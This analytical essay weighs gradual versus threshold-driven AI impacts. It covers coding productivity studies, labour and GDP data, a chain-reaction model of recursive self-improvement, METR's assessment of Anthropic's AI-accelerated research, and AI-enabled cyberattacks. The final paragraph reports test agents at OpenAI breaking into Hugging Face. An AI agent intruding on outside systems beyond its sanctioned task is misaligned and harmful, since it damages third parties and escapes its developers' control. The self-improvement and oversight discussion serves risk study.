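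Earlier studies of programmers had mixed results. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers and found that they completed 26% more tasks with a tool that suggests the next lines of code. In another trial, AI made experienced developers working on open-source programs 19% slower. He and colleagues suggest that such trials were too short to capture the gains that come with practice, and that AI helps less with old and complicated code.

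### More code, but not many more products

Many steps remain between a pull request and a product that someone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work through more of these steps in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on when each one used AI, and compared developers who started using a new kind of AI tool with similar developers who had not.

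Each generation of AI coding tools increased the number of commits, which are saved changes to code. Tools that complete a line of code raised it by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are versions made available to users. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total app use did not rise.

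Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to steps that still need people. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. With their estimate, the weak-link formula in the previous section implies that output would rise by only about 26% if AI could do unlimited amounts of the half of software work it is best at. Output would slightly more than double if that share were 90%.

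Total app use can understate the benefit to users, because people have limited time to spend on their phones. A better map or banking app might replace a worse one without increasing total use. Releases are a fairer measure, but they also leave out quality, and a developer may put more changes into each one. The true gain to users could therefore be larger or smaller than 30%, but it is very unlikely to be close to the 180% increase in commits.

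### Has AI replaced programmers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, use software engineering to argue against the idea of a capability threshold. They divide the work into the same three parts as Narayanan did in his July talk, call it a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" and apply the same division to many other kinds of office work. They argue that AI compresses the "execute" layer, but that better models alone will not remove the need for people in the "decide" and "deliver" layers.

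They believe there is already enough evidence to reject the claim that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches a certain level of capability. They expect most other professions to be even better protected than software, which has few regulatory barriers. Part of their evidence comes from New York, which in March 2025 became the first American state to add a box about AI to the form that companies file before large layoffs. Willison, summarising the essay, writes that the data still do not show AI causing mass unemployment.

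The evidence is strong against the prediction that the models of 2025 would replace the staff of software companies, but weaker against a threshold that AI has not yet reached. If AI still cannot decide what to build, people on both sides would expect the programmers who make those decisions to keep their jobs. The comparison with other professions is also less secure than it looks. Companies may want much more code when it becomes cheaper, which protects programmers' jobs, but a town does not need many more tax returns when they become cheaper to prepare.

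Layoff notices can also miss an important kind of job loss, because a company does not have to file one when it stops hiring graduates and waits for older staff to retire.

### Young workers and the wider job market

Carollo and colleagues find some evidence that AI is already affecting people early in their careers and workers in a few narrow occupations. The best-known evidence comes from "Canaries", a Stanford University study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

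The 19% gap is measured relative to the comparison group, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment in both groups had started at 100 and the comparison group had grown to 110, the gap would put the exposed group at about 89. Employment in the exposed group would then have fallen by about 11%, and the rest of the gap would come from growth in the comparison group.

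Remote work might explain part of the decline in young workers' employment. Jobs that consist mostly of reading and writing on a computer are easy for AI to help with and easy to do from home. Beginners learn less when their colleagues are not in the room, so firms that moved to remote work may have decided to hire experienced people instead, or to send junior work abroad. To separate the two causes, researchers could compare jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do. If employment of young workers fell only in the jobs exposed to AI, remote work would be a poor explanation.

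US hiring was weak in 2026, but unemployment did not surge. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* reports that the country lost 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of about 86,000, but the unemployment rate fell to 4%. Employment in finance, where AI can do much of the paperwork, was 129,000 below its May 2025 peak, but employment in professional and business services hardly changed over the month. These figures do not show what caused the changes.

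Layoffs and discharges were also little changed from August to September, at about 1.6 million, while the number of workers who quit rose to 3.4 million, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Workers seldom quit in large numbers when they expect trouble finding another job.

### The boom in building AI

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost twice as fast as in the second and above the government's first estimate of 3.4%. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributes the higher figure to consumer spending and to business investment in software and AI infrastructure. A single quarter is a poor guide to the trend, since growth fell from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.2% in the fourth.

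*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to the first estimate. This growth came from building AI and would have appeared even if nobody had used the new equipment yet. It also adds less to GDP than the amount spent, because many of the chips are imported. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, including $600 million on imported chips, American GDP rises by $400 million. Home building shrank at a rate of 3.3% in the same quarter, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centres. Andrew Husby, an economist at BNP Paribas, said that AI construction was supporting growth but was not the only thing driving it.

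The construction boom has also affected prices. Data centres need the same memory chips as phones and laptops, and in October smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). Carollo and colleagues find that AI has raised prices enough to increase overall inflation.

So AI has already had one fairly quick effect on the whole economy, which depended on investors expecting firms to learn to use AI well, not on firms actually doing so. Those expectations could reverse quickly. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, has acknowledged that share prices could fall steeply if the investment does not earn the expected returns.

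### Is AI making workers more productive?

If AI brings a large economic benefit, it should eventually show up in labour productivity, the amount workers produce in an hour. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune, as output rose by 3.7% and hours worked barely changed. Statisticians calculated the productivity figure before they revised GDP upwards, so the final figure may be higher.

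Over a full year, the rise in productivity was less dramatic, at 2.1%. Productivity had grown by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, an article in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet. Productivity growth therefore slowed a little while AI use was spreading fastest.

Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. But the later period began three years before ChatGPT came out. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement probably has causes older than generative AI, and that AI has contributed little so far.

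Even a useful technology could be hard to detect in these figures. Suppose 41% of workers use AI and each saves two hours in a 40-hour week. If their employers turned all the saved time into extra output, productivity would rise by about 2%. Spread over three years, that is 0.7 percentage points a year, less than the difference between growth in 2024 and growth in 2025. The actual gain would be smaller because workers spend some of the saved time checking the AI's work or waiting for a colleague.

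Workers' share of what businesses produce fell to 53% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. The share had already been falling for about two decades before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the main cause of the long decline, although a falling share is what one would expect if machines were taking over work from people.

Officials at the Federal Reserve draw different conclusions about the future from the same statistics. Rugaber reports that Warsh thinks AI could speed up the search for new ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. Philip Jefferson, the vice chair, was more cautious in his November speech *New technology, old questions*. He expects AI to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually" (quoted by Stocktwits) and says the timing and size of the gains are uncertain. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026)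 likewise notes that the productivity gains from earlier technological revolutions met obstacles and took time.

Jefferson's forecast fits the evidence so far better than Warsh's. Warsh's forecast depends on AI changing how people make discoveries. Even if that were happening, it could not yet have much effect on the 2026 productivity figures, because a new material found in a laboratory this year would take years to reach a factory.

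### Could a fast change look like this at first?

Suppose AI raised output by 0.1% in 2025 and 0.2% in 2026. If it adds another 0.1 percentage points each year, the total will reach 0.7% in 2031. If the effect doubles each year instead, it will reach 6.4%. The two paths are identical in 2025 and 2026, and the effect in each of those years is smaller than the government's revision to a single quarter's GDP. The national figures are therefore compatible with both decades of slow diffusion and the start of a much faster change.

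The studies of programmers are more informative because they follow the same people over time. They show that an enthusiastic company needed most of a year to double its code output, and much of the gain disappeared before it reached users. This counts against the idea that a strong new model can transform work within weeks of its release. It does not show that the rest of the economy will need decades, since the company also replaced much of its human review in under a year.

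All this evidence also lags behind the technology. The data from the software company end in April 2026, and Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If firms take nine months to learn to use a new model well, as those developers did, Astra's effects on their output would not be clear before the summer of 2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already agreed with three *AI 2027* authors that AI would seem normal until someone built strong AGI, and none of the systems in these studies meets their definition of strong AGI. Gradual effects in 2026 therefore fit both groups' expectations and don't show which group is right about what comes later.

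## Would AI that does AI research be a real threshold?

*AI 2027* predicts that AI will stop looking like a normal technology once AI companies use it to do their own research, with each model helping to build a better one. This is the strongest candidate for a capability threshold because it avoids most of the delays that slow adoption elsewhere.

This loop could lead to a sudden change if it is strong enough to keep speeding up by itself. Otherwise, it would only make research somewhat faster. Nuclear physicists faced a similar question when they tried to start the first chain reaction.

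### The Chicago pile

Physicists use *k* for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Suppose 1,000 atoms split at once. If *k* is 0.9, they cause 900 more fissions, those cause 810, and within 100 rounds the reaction has died out. If *k* is 1.1, the hundredth round contains about 14 million fissions. Criticality is the point between these two cases, where *k* equals 1.

Fermi's team in Chicago built their reactor, which they called a pile, from layers of graphite and uranium. With each new layer, a smaller share of the neutrons escaped, which raised *k* slightly. The team measured the neutrons as the pile grew, so Fermi could predict roughly how many layers he would need. On 2 December 1942 they pulled out the last of the neutron-absorbing rods, and *k* rose to about 1.0006.

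In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, used the pile to explain how AI might improve itself. The last layer was much like the ones before it, but adding it made the reaction grow by itself instead of dying out. Likewise, a small improvement in AI's ability to do research might let it improve without human researchers.

The reaction in Chicago grew slowly, however, doubling about every two minutes, which gave the physicists plenty of time to push the rods back in. A little under 1% of the neutrons from uranium come out late, often several seconds after the atom splits, and the reaction was slow because the pile could not sustain it without them. A bomb crosses the same threshold, but its *k* is so much higher that the reaction grows without the late neutrons. Each round takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, and the explosion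 is over in about a millionth of a second.

Grace distinguishes the chain reaction from the bomb's jump in explosive power, which came from the energy each fission releases. The Chicago pile reached criticality but produced only about half a watt. So even if AI research has a point of criticality, the bomb is no reason to expect a huge jump in capability there.

### How strong does the loop have to be?

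A simple model from the economics of research shows what criticality would mean for AI. Let *A* be the quality of a company's AI software, measured by how much the company gets out of the same computers, and let *R* be the company's research effort. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times the effort to double its pace, perhaps because researchers get in each other's way or try the same ideas. The number β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time the software becomes four times as good.

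While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as the company can hire. If AI does all of it, *R* grows with *A*, because software that is twice as good can do twice as much research on the same computers. Replacing *R* with *A* gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ−β)

The ratio λ/β now has the same role as *k* in the pile. If it is above 1, each improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and progress speeds up, while below 1 progress slows down. The table shows four cases in which β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months.

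| λ | λ/β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 12.9 months | 22 months | 14 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 11.2 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

When λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. When λ is 1, they would fit into about 41 months. In the model, software therefore becomes infinitely good by those dates, which is unrealistic because some physical limit would slow the research down long before then.

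Crossing the line need not cause a sudden change. The first three doublings take about 34 months with a ratio of 1.2, and about 39 months with a ratio of 0.8, which is below the line. A company that watched its progress for three years might not be able to tell whether it had crossed the line. A sudden change requires a ratio well above 1, as a bomb requires a *k* well above 1.

The loop is weaker if researchers need computers to test their ideas. Suppose research effort depends equally on the work of AI researchers and on computing power for experiments, so that *R* is proportional to the square root of each. If the company cannot get more computers, making its AI researchers four times as productive only doubles *R*. This halves the ratio in every row of the table. The case that ran away in 41 months then has a ratio of exactly 1, and progress no longer speeds up.

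A feedback loop below the threshold can still make a large difference. A pile with a *k* below 1 multiplies the neutrons from a source placed inside it by 1/(1 − *k*), so a *k* of 0.5 doubles them and a *k* of 0.9 multiplies them by ten. AI that helps with research would likewise multiply the long-run growth that a company gets from hiring people and buying computers. Progress would be faster but would still depend on the company's spending.

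In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published by METR in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new model of the same loop and whether the loop could be strong enough to sustain itself. The answer depends on numbers such as λ and β, which are hard to measure from outside an AI company. Most of the evidence so far concerns the simpler question of how much AI speeds up the people who do the research.

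### Eight times as much code

The earliest measurements in 2026 covered programming, which is only part of AI research. In February, METR (2026) described a second trial with developers of open-source software, 10 from its earlier study and 47 new ones. Among the new developers, the estimated effect of AI on working speed was only about 4%, and the margin of error included zero. METR still thought that AI probably made developers faster, but it could not tell by how much, because developers who would benefit most from AI tended not to take part, and participants tended to leave out the tasks where it would help most.

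Anthropic's own figures were much higher. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company's developers wrote eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the model Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" and thought the true gain was also a little below the survey's fourfold figure.

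There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research. It criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited earlier research in which people misjudged their own gains from AI. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

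In July, METR (2026) worked out what eight times as much code would imply for a researcher's work as a whole. If extra code were of little use without more planning and analysis, a researcher who could code much faster would move much of her time from coding to those tasks, so the amount of code would rise less than her coding speed.

Suppose she used to spend half her time on code and half on everything else, and the two are fairly strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. AI would have to make her coding about 23 times as fast for her to produce eight times as much code, because she would cut her coding time from 50% to 17%. She would then do about 1.7 times as much of everything else, and her research overall would be about 2.7 times as productive. If the two were easier to substitute, with σ at 1, she would keep dividing her time equally, so coding eight times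 as fast would be enough, and her research would be about 2.8 times as productive.

The result changes little even if AI writes longer code than people do and the real increase was only fourfold. The first calculation would still give an overall gain of about 2.1, and less for researchers who had spent less than half their time on code. So Anthropic's staff probably did become much more productive, but by less than the eightfold figure or the survey suggests.

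### What AI agents could do without help

Research also requires good judgement about which results to believe. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, but they fit Narayanan's view that the work between well-defined tasks is the hardest part to automate.

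OpenAI's data on its own research tasks show a similar weakness. Naam reports that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row and nobody corrected the mistakes, it would succeed about 22% of the time.

Anthropic published an index in September 2026 that sorts its research work by how much of it Claude does. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none entirely by itself. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

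In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement), Zvi reports that Todd extended this trend and found that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months makes this forecast hard to dismiss. But leading a project under supervision is a different ability from running one alone, and rapid growth in the first does not show when the second will appear.

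Naam argues that even research done entirely by AI might not produce runaway progress. He estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He thinks AI already makes researchers more productive and that powerful models can train and improve smaller ones. He expects AI to improve itself without people at some point, but with diminishing returns, and he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

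If by strength he means a ratio like λ/β, its value would be between 0.1 and 0.2. AI would then raise the long-run rate of progress by 11% to 25%, according to the formula for a pile with a neutron source. A much larger lasting increase would be evidence against his estimate.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined internal data on Anthropic's benchmark scores, computing power, research methods and use of AI. They also held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it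 free use of its models.

METR found, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That is about two years of progress at the earlier pace in each year. By AI Impacts' standard, this is an acceleration rather than a discontinuity.

Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR weighed everything it had seen and judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be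 surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

Many of the new scores came from models that Anthropic had not released, which helps explain why the public record looked steadier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, which the company finished training between July and October. Zvi points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that Mythos was a single step up and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate.

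METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, and Bot Mutiny's rough guess is 80%. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Other causes probably contributed a lot when progress first sped up in late 2025. METR is confident that Anthropic was not increasing its computing power for training any faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation.

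The researchers still directed the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, and METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Some researchers reported early signs that this would soon change. The assessment is therefore strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but not that AI can do the research without people.

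METR also looked for anything that would stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power for experiments or new ideas. It found no significant bottleneck. But in the passages that Zvi quotes, METR says it was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times in 11 weeks as it learned more.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

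Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The full version was about 100 pages long. The missing parts include key estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods had improved and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could tell readers which conclusions depended on the removed evidence but could not disclose it, so readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

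Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes his defence that full disclosure "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". This is a reasonable concern if the methods speed up research. It also means that companies have more reason to hide evidence of self-improvement as that evidence gets stronger.

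METR had reasons to guard against being either too lenient or too harsh. It relies on companies for access and acknowledged that criticising the cuts could reduce that access in future. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

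The result surprised some well-informed people. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Researchers are more convincing when unwelcome evidence has changed their minds. Even so, the public evidence comes mainly from one index at one company over a single year.

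Benchmarks are also a narrow measure of progress. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade automatically. AI research often involves messier tasks, such as deciding why an experiment failed. If models are improving more slowly at those, the loop will be weaker than the scores suggest.

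### Is twice as fast enough to run away?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, thinks the assessment suggests that superintelligence will arrive much sooner than most outside researchers expect. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast. Capabilities improve through better methods and more computing power. Anthropic was adding computing power for training at much the same rate as before, so the entire acceleration had to come from better methods.

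If better methods supplied half to two thirds of earlier progress, they would now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double, which matches Cotra's estimate. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

Researchers also need computers to test new methods. Cotra assumes that their work and their computing power for experiments matter equally, so discovering methods two to three times as fast on the same computers would require four to nine times as much work. She raises the figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each researcher would then have to do about ten days' work in a day. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, although such estimates have been unreliable before.

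Cotra argues that these gains could compound, because better models would speed up the researchers further, and the researchers would produce the next models sooner. She argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But under her assumptions, each further doubling of the pace would also be much harder. For progress to reach four times its old rate, methods would have to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast, which would require 30 to 49 times as much work. That is about five times the increase in work that the first doubling required, and it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

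A fivefold increase might still come quickly. According to The Indian Express, the 12-fold gain that staff reported was double what they had reported a few months earlier for an older model. If their gains doubled every four months, they would grow fivefold in a little over nine months. But a year of faster progress does not show that each gain will produce the next, which a self-sustaining loop requires.

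Anthropic's progress could have doubled in speed even if its feedback loop were far below the critical threshold. Useful AI tools give researchers a large boost when they first arrive, and the first year could look much the same in three different cases. If the boost then stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate as ideas became harder to find. If AI kept improving just enough to offset this, the faster rate would last. If AI improved by more than that, progress would keep speeding up.

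Companies can also buy some of the extra research effort. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but companies also use computing power to run AI agents. If Anthropic spent ten times as much on running agents as it had a year earlier, much of the gain would come from the spending and would stop growing when the spending did, unless the models had also become much better at research. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, guesses that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as members of the public do. If so, part of their advantage comes from a budget that cannot keep multiplying for long.

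METR's result still makes Naam's estimate less likely. A loop between a tenth and a fifth of the critical strength would raise progress by at most 25% in the long run, far less than the increase of about 70% from AI that METR's figures imply. Naam could be right only if much of the current speed-up is temporary or METR has overestimated it. The evidence so far suggests that the loop is stronger than he thought, but cannot show whether it has reached the critical strength.

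### Anthropic's own line

Anthropic has a safety threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the company reaches it when its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in computing power. Anthropic chose the factor of two, which has no special significance in the model of the loop. A company could reach the threshold with a loop on either side of the critical line.

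Although the definition includes a number, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. Brinsa adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. According to KSL, METR concluded overall that the public version understated the acceleration.

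METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Shortly before METR published its findings, Anthropic wrote in a document for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold's definition. Cotra read the definition alongside METR's assessment and concluded that the company had already met it.

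The disagreement is partly about a few hundredths on a scale with a much larger margin of error. But it also shows that a company can approach or cross an important threshold months before the public hears about it. In a statement on 5 November, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. He agreed with METR that AI was speeding up research and that the pace could increase further.

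AI companies have no instrument like Fermi's to show whether the loop is growing by itself, so they have to estimate its strength from benchmark scores, staff surveys and a short history of models, each of which used more computing power than the last.

### From faster research to a changed society

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast gradual effects but concede that self-improvement could bring some discontinuities. That exception matters more now than when they wrote in 2025, because METR's assessment suggests that AI is speeding up the work that produces better AI.

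Outside the AI companies, faster research might speed up AI's effects by less than it speeds up AI development. Suppose that at the old pace, AI would be able to plan cancer treatment well in four years, and hospitals would then take six years to adopt it. If research went twice as fast, the capability would arrive in two years, and most patients would benefit after eight years instead of ten, which shortens the wait by only a fifth.

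The effects would come much sooner if better AI also shortened the six years, as the AI Futures Project expects. But helping a hospital reorganise is a messy task, and METR is least certain that progress has sped up on messy tasks.

Faster research could still leave institutions less time to adjust to each new capability. If time horizons double every four months, the ten doublings in the earlier example take 40 months, but at twice the pace they take 20. If a firm needs nine months to learn to use a model well, time horizons would grow almost fivefold in that period at the old pace, and more than twentyfold at the new one. The firm might wait for the next model before reorganising its work, or have to start again before it had finished. In either case, the gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for would widen, and a firm that later learned to adopt AI quickly would have much more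 to gain at once.

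## Can attacks or strategic advantage come faster than economic change?

A hospital may need years to adopt an AI system that reads scans, but criminals could use AI to break into its computers as soon as they had a suitable model. Slow adoption, the main reason to expect gradual economic change, offers little protection against such attacks, because they can harm a hospital that has not adopted AI. Similarly, a government might use a new capability against an enemy state long before its own economy had changed.

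### Attackers do not wait for adoption

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, finds that Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits the economic evidence. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. He also accepts that new technologies are often dangerous until regulation catches up, as in meatpacking and coal mining.

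Thompson is much more worried about AI's dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan summarise this part of his argument in their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* He points to attacks on computer systems and to biological weapons. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling models that are too dangerous.

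Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Their forecast of gradual economic change therefore does not cover misuse. Their separate argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand harm and recover from it.

Their main evidence comes from the history of computer security. For years, programs have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone, including criminals, could download these programs, yet they became mainly defensive tools. A software company can search its own product more thoroughly than an outsider can, and it can fix the flaws it finds.

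Kapoor and Narayanan recall a brief period when malicious programs that spread by themselves across the internet completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society recovered, but the precedent they cite does include a sudden wave of attacks. They think AI might upset the balance again, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended.

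The comparison with older tools also leaves out user skill, since those tools were most useful to specialists. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, in which the company says that engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but if it is accurate, AI could increase the number of capable attackers as well as the number of flaws they know about.

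Defence also depends on adoption in a way that attack does not. When a software company repairs a flaw, every customer has to install the repair, and a hospital may delay because it cannot switch off its machines. Suppose hospitals install the repair at times spread evenly over the 60 days after release, and criminals need 50 days to start using the flaw. One hospital in six is still exposed when the attacks begin. If AI cuts the criminals' time to 10 days, five in six are exposed.

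The change could be even sharper if every hospital took 30 days to install a repair. None would be exposed until criminals could exploit a flaw in less than 30 days, and then all of them would be. Steady progress in AI could therefore cause a sudden rise in successful attacks. AI can also help defenders write repairs faster, but that does little for a hospital that doesn't install them. The institutional slowness that protects workers from sudden job losses would make the harm from these attacks worse.

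Biological attacks involve more steps. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may make some of the necessary information easier to get, but an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. They want governments to strengthen defences at those steps, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic biological material to screen orders better. Such checks would help whether or not the attacker used AI. If AI became good at teaching practical skills, attackers could acquire them more easily, but they would still have to obtain the materials.

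### What happened to computer security in 2026?

METR researchers compared the number of software flaws disclosed in 2026 with the number in 2025. They found that disclosures had accelerated sharply, both in widely used programs and in databases that cover all software. By early August, the US national database had recorded as many flaws for 2026 as for all of 2025.

| Product or publisher | Flaws disclosed in all of 2025 | Flaws disclosed in part of 2026 | Of these, credited to AI |
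|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 26 |

At these rates, OpenSSL would end the year with about 11 times as many disclosed flaws as in 2025, and Microsoft with about 2.5 times as many. AI clearly contributed to the rise at OpenSSL. Its contribution at Microsoft is harder to judge, because AI is credited in only 1.3% of the records and people do not always say how they found a flaw. Companies may also have spent more on older methods of finding flaws because they feared AI. METR used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and it warns that some mistakes probably remain.

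Many of the flaws that AI found were minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across the sources that rate severity, the number of more serious flaws also grew, though generally more slowly than the number of less serious ones.

In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, but the security company VulnCheck counted only 10% more flaws that attackers had exploited. The ratio of exploited to disclosed flaws therefore fell by about a quarter. The American government's cyber security agency keeps a list of exploited flaws, which also grew more slowly than the number of disclosures.

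These figures suggest that defenders have so far gained at least as much from AI as attackers have. A company usually discloses a flaw when it has a repair ready, so more disclosures partly reflect more repairs. But VulnCheck warns that attackers often begin using a flaw months or even years after its disclosure, so flaws disclosed in 2026 may do their damage later. The count is also a poor measure of damage, since criminals might use one flaw against a single shop and another against a thousand hospitals.

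Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to Mythos Preview and, in April, promising up to $100 million worth of free use of the model to people who would find and repair flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, because they do not reach most schools, power companies and small agencies. They want public funding for AI-assisted security tests at these organizations and for rewards to experts who report flaws in products outside the technology industry.

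Restricting customers' access does not prevent accidents inside an AI company. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI system can therefore harm an outside organisation before any criminal obtains it or any business adopts it, and a forecast based on how fast customers adopt AI would miss this harm. One incident is not enough to establish how common such accidents will become.

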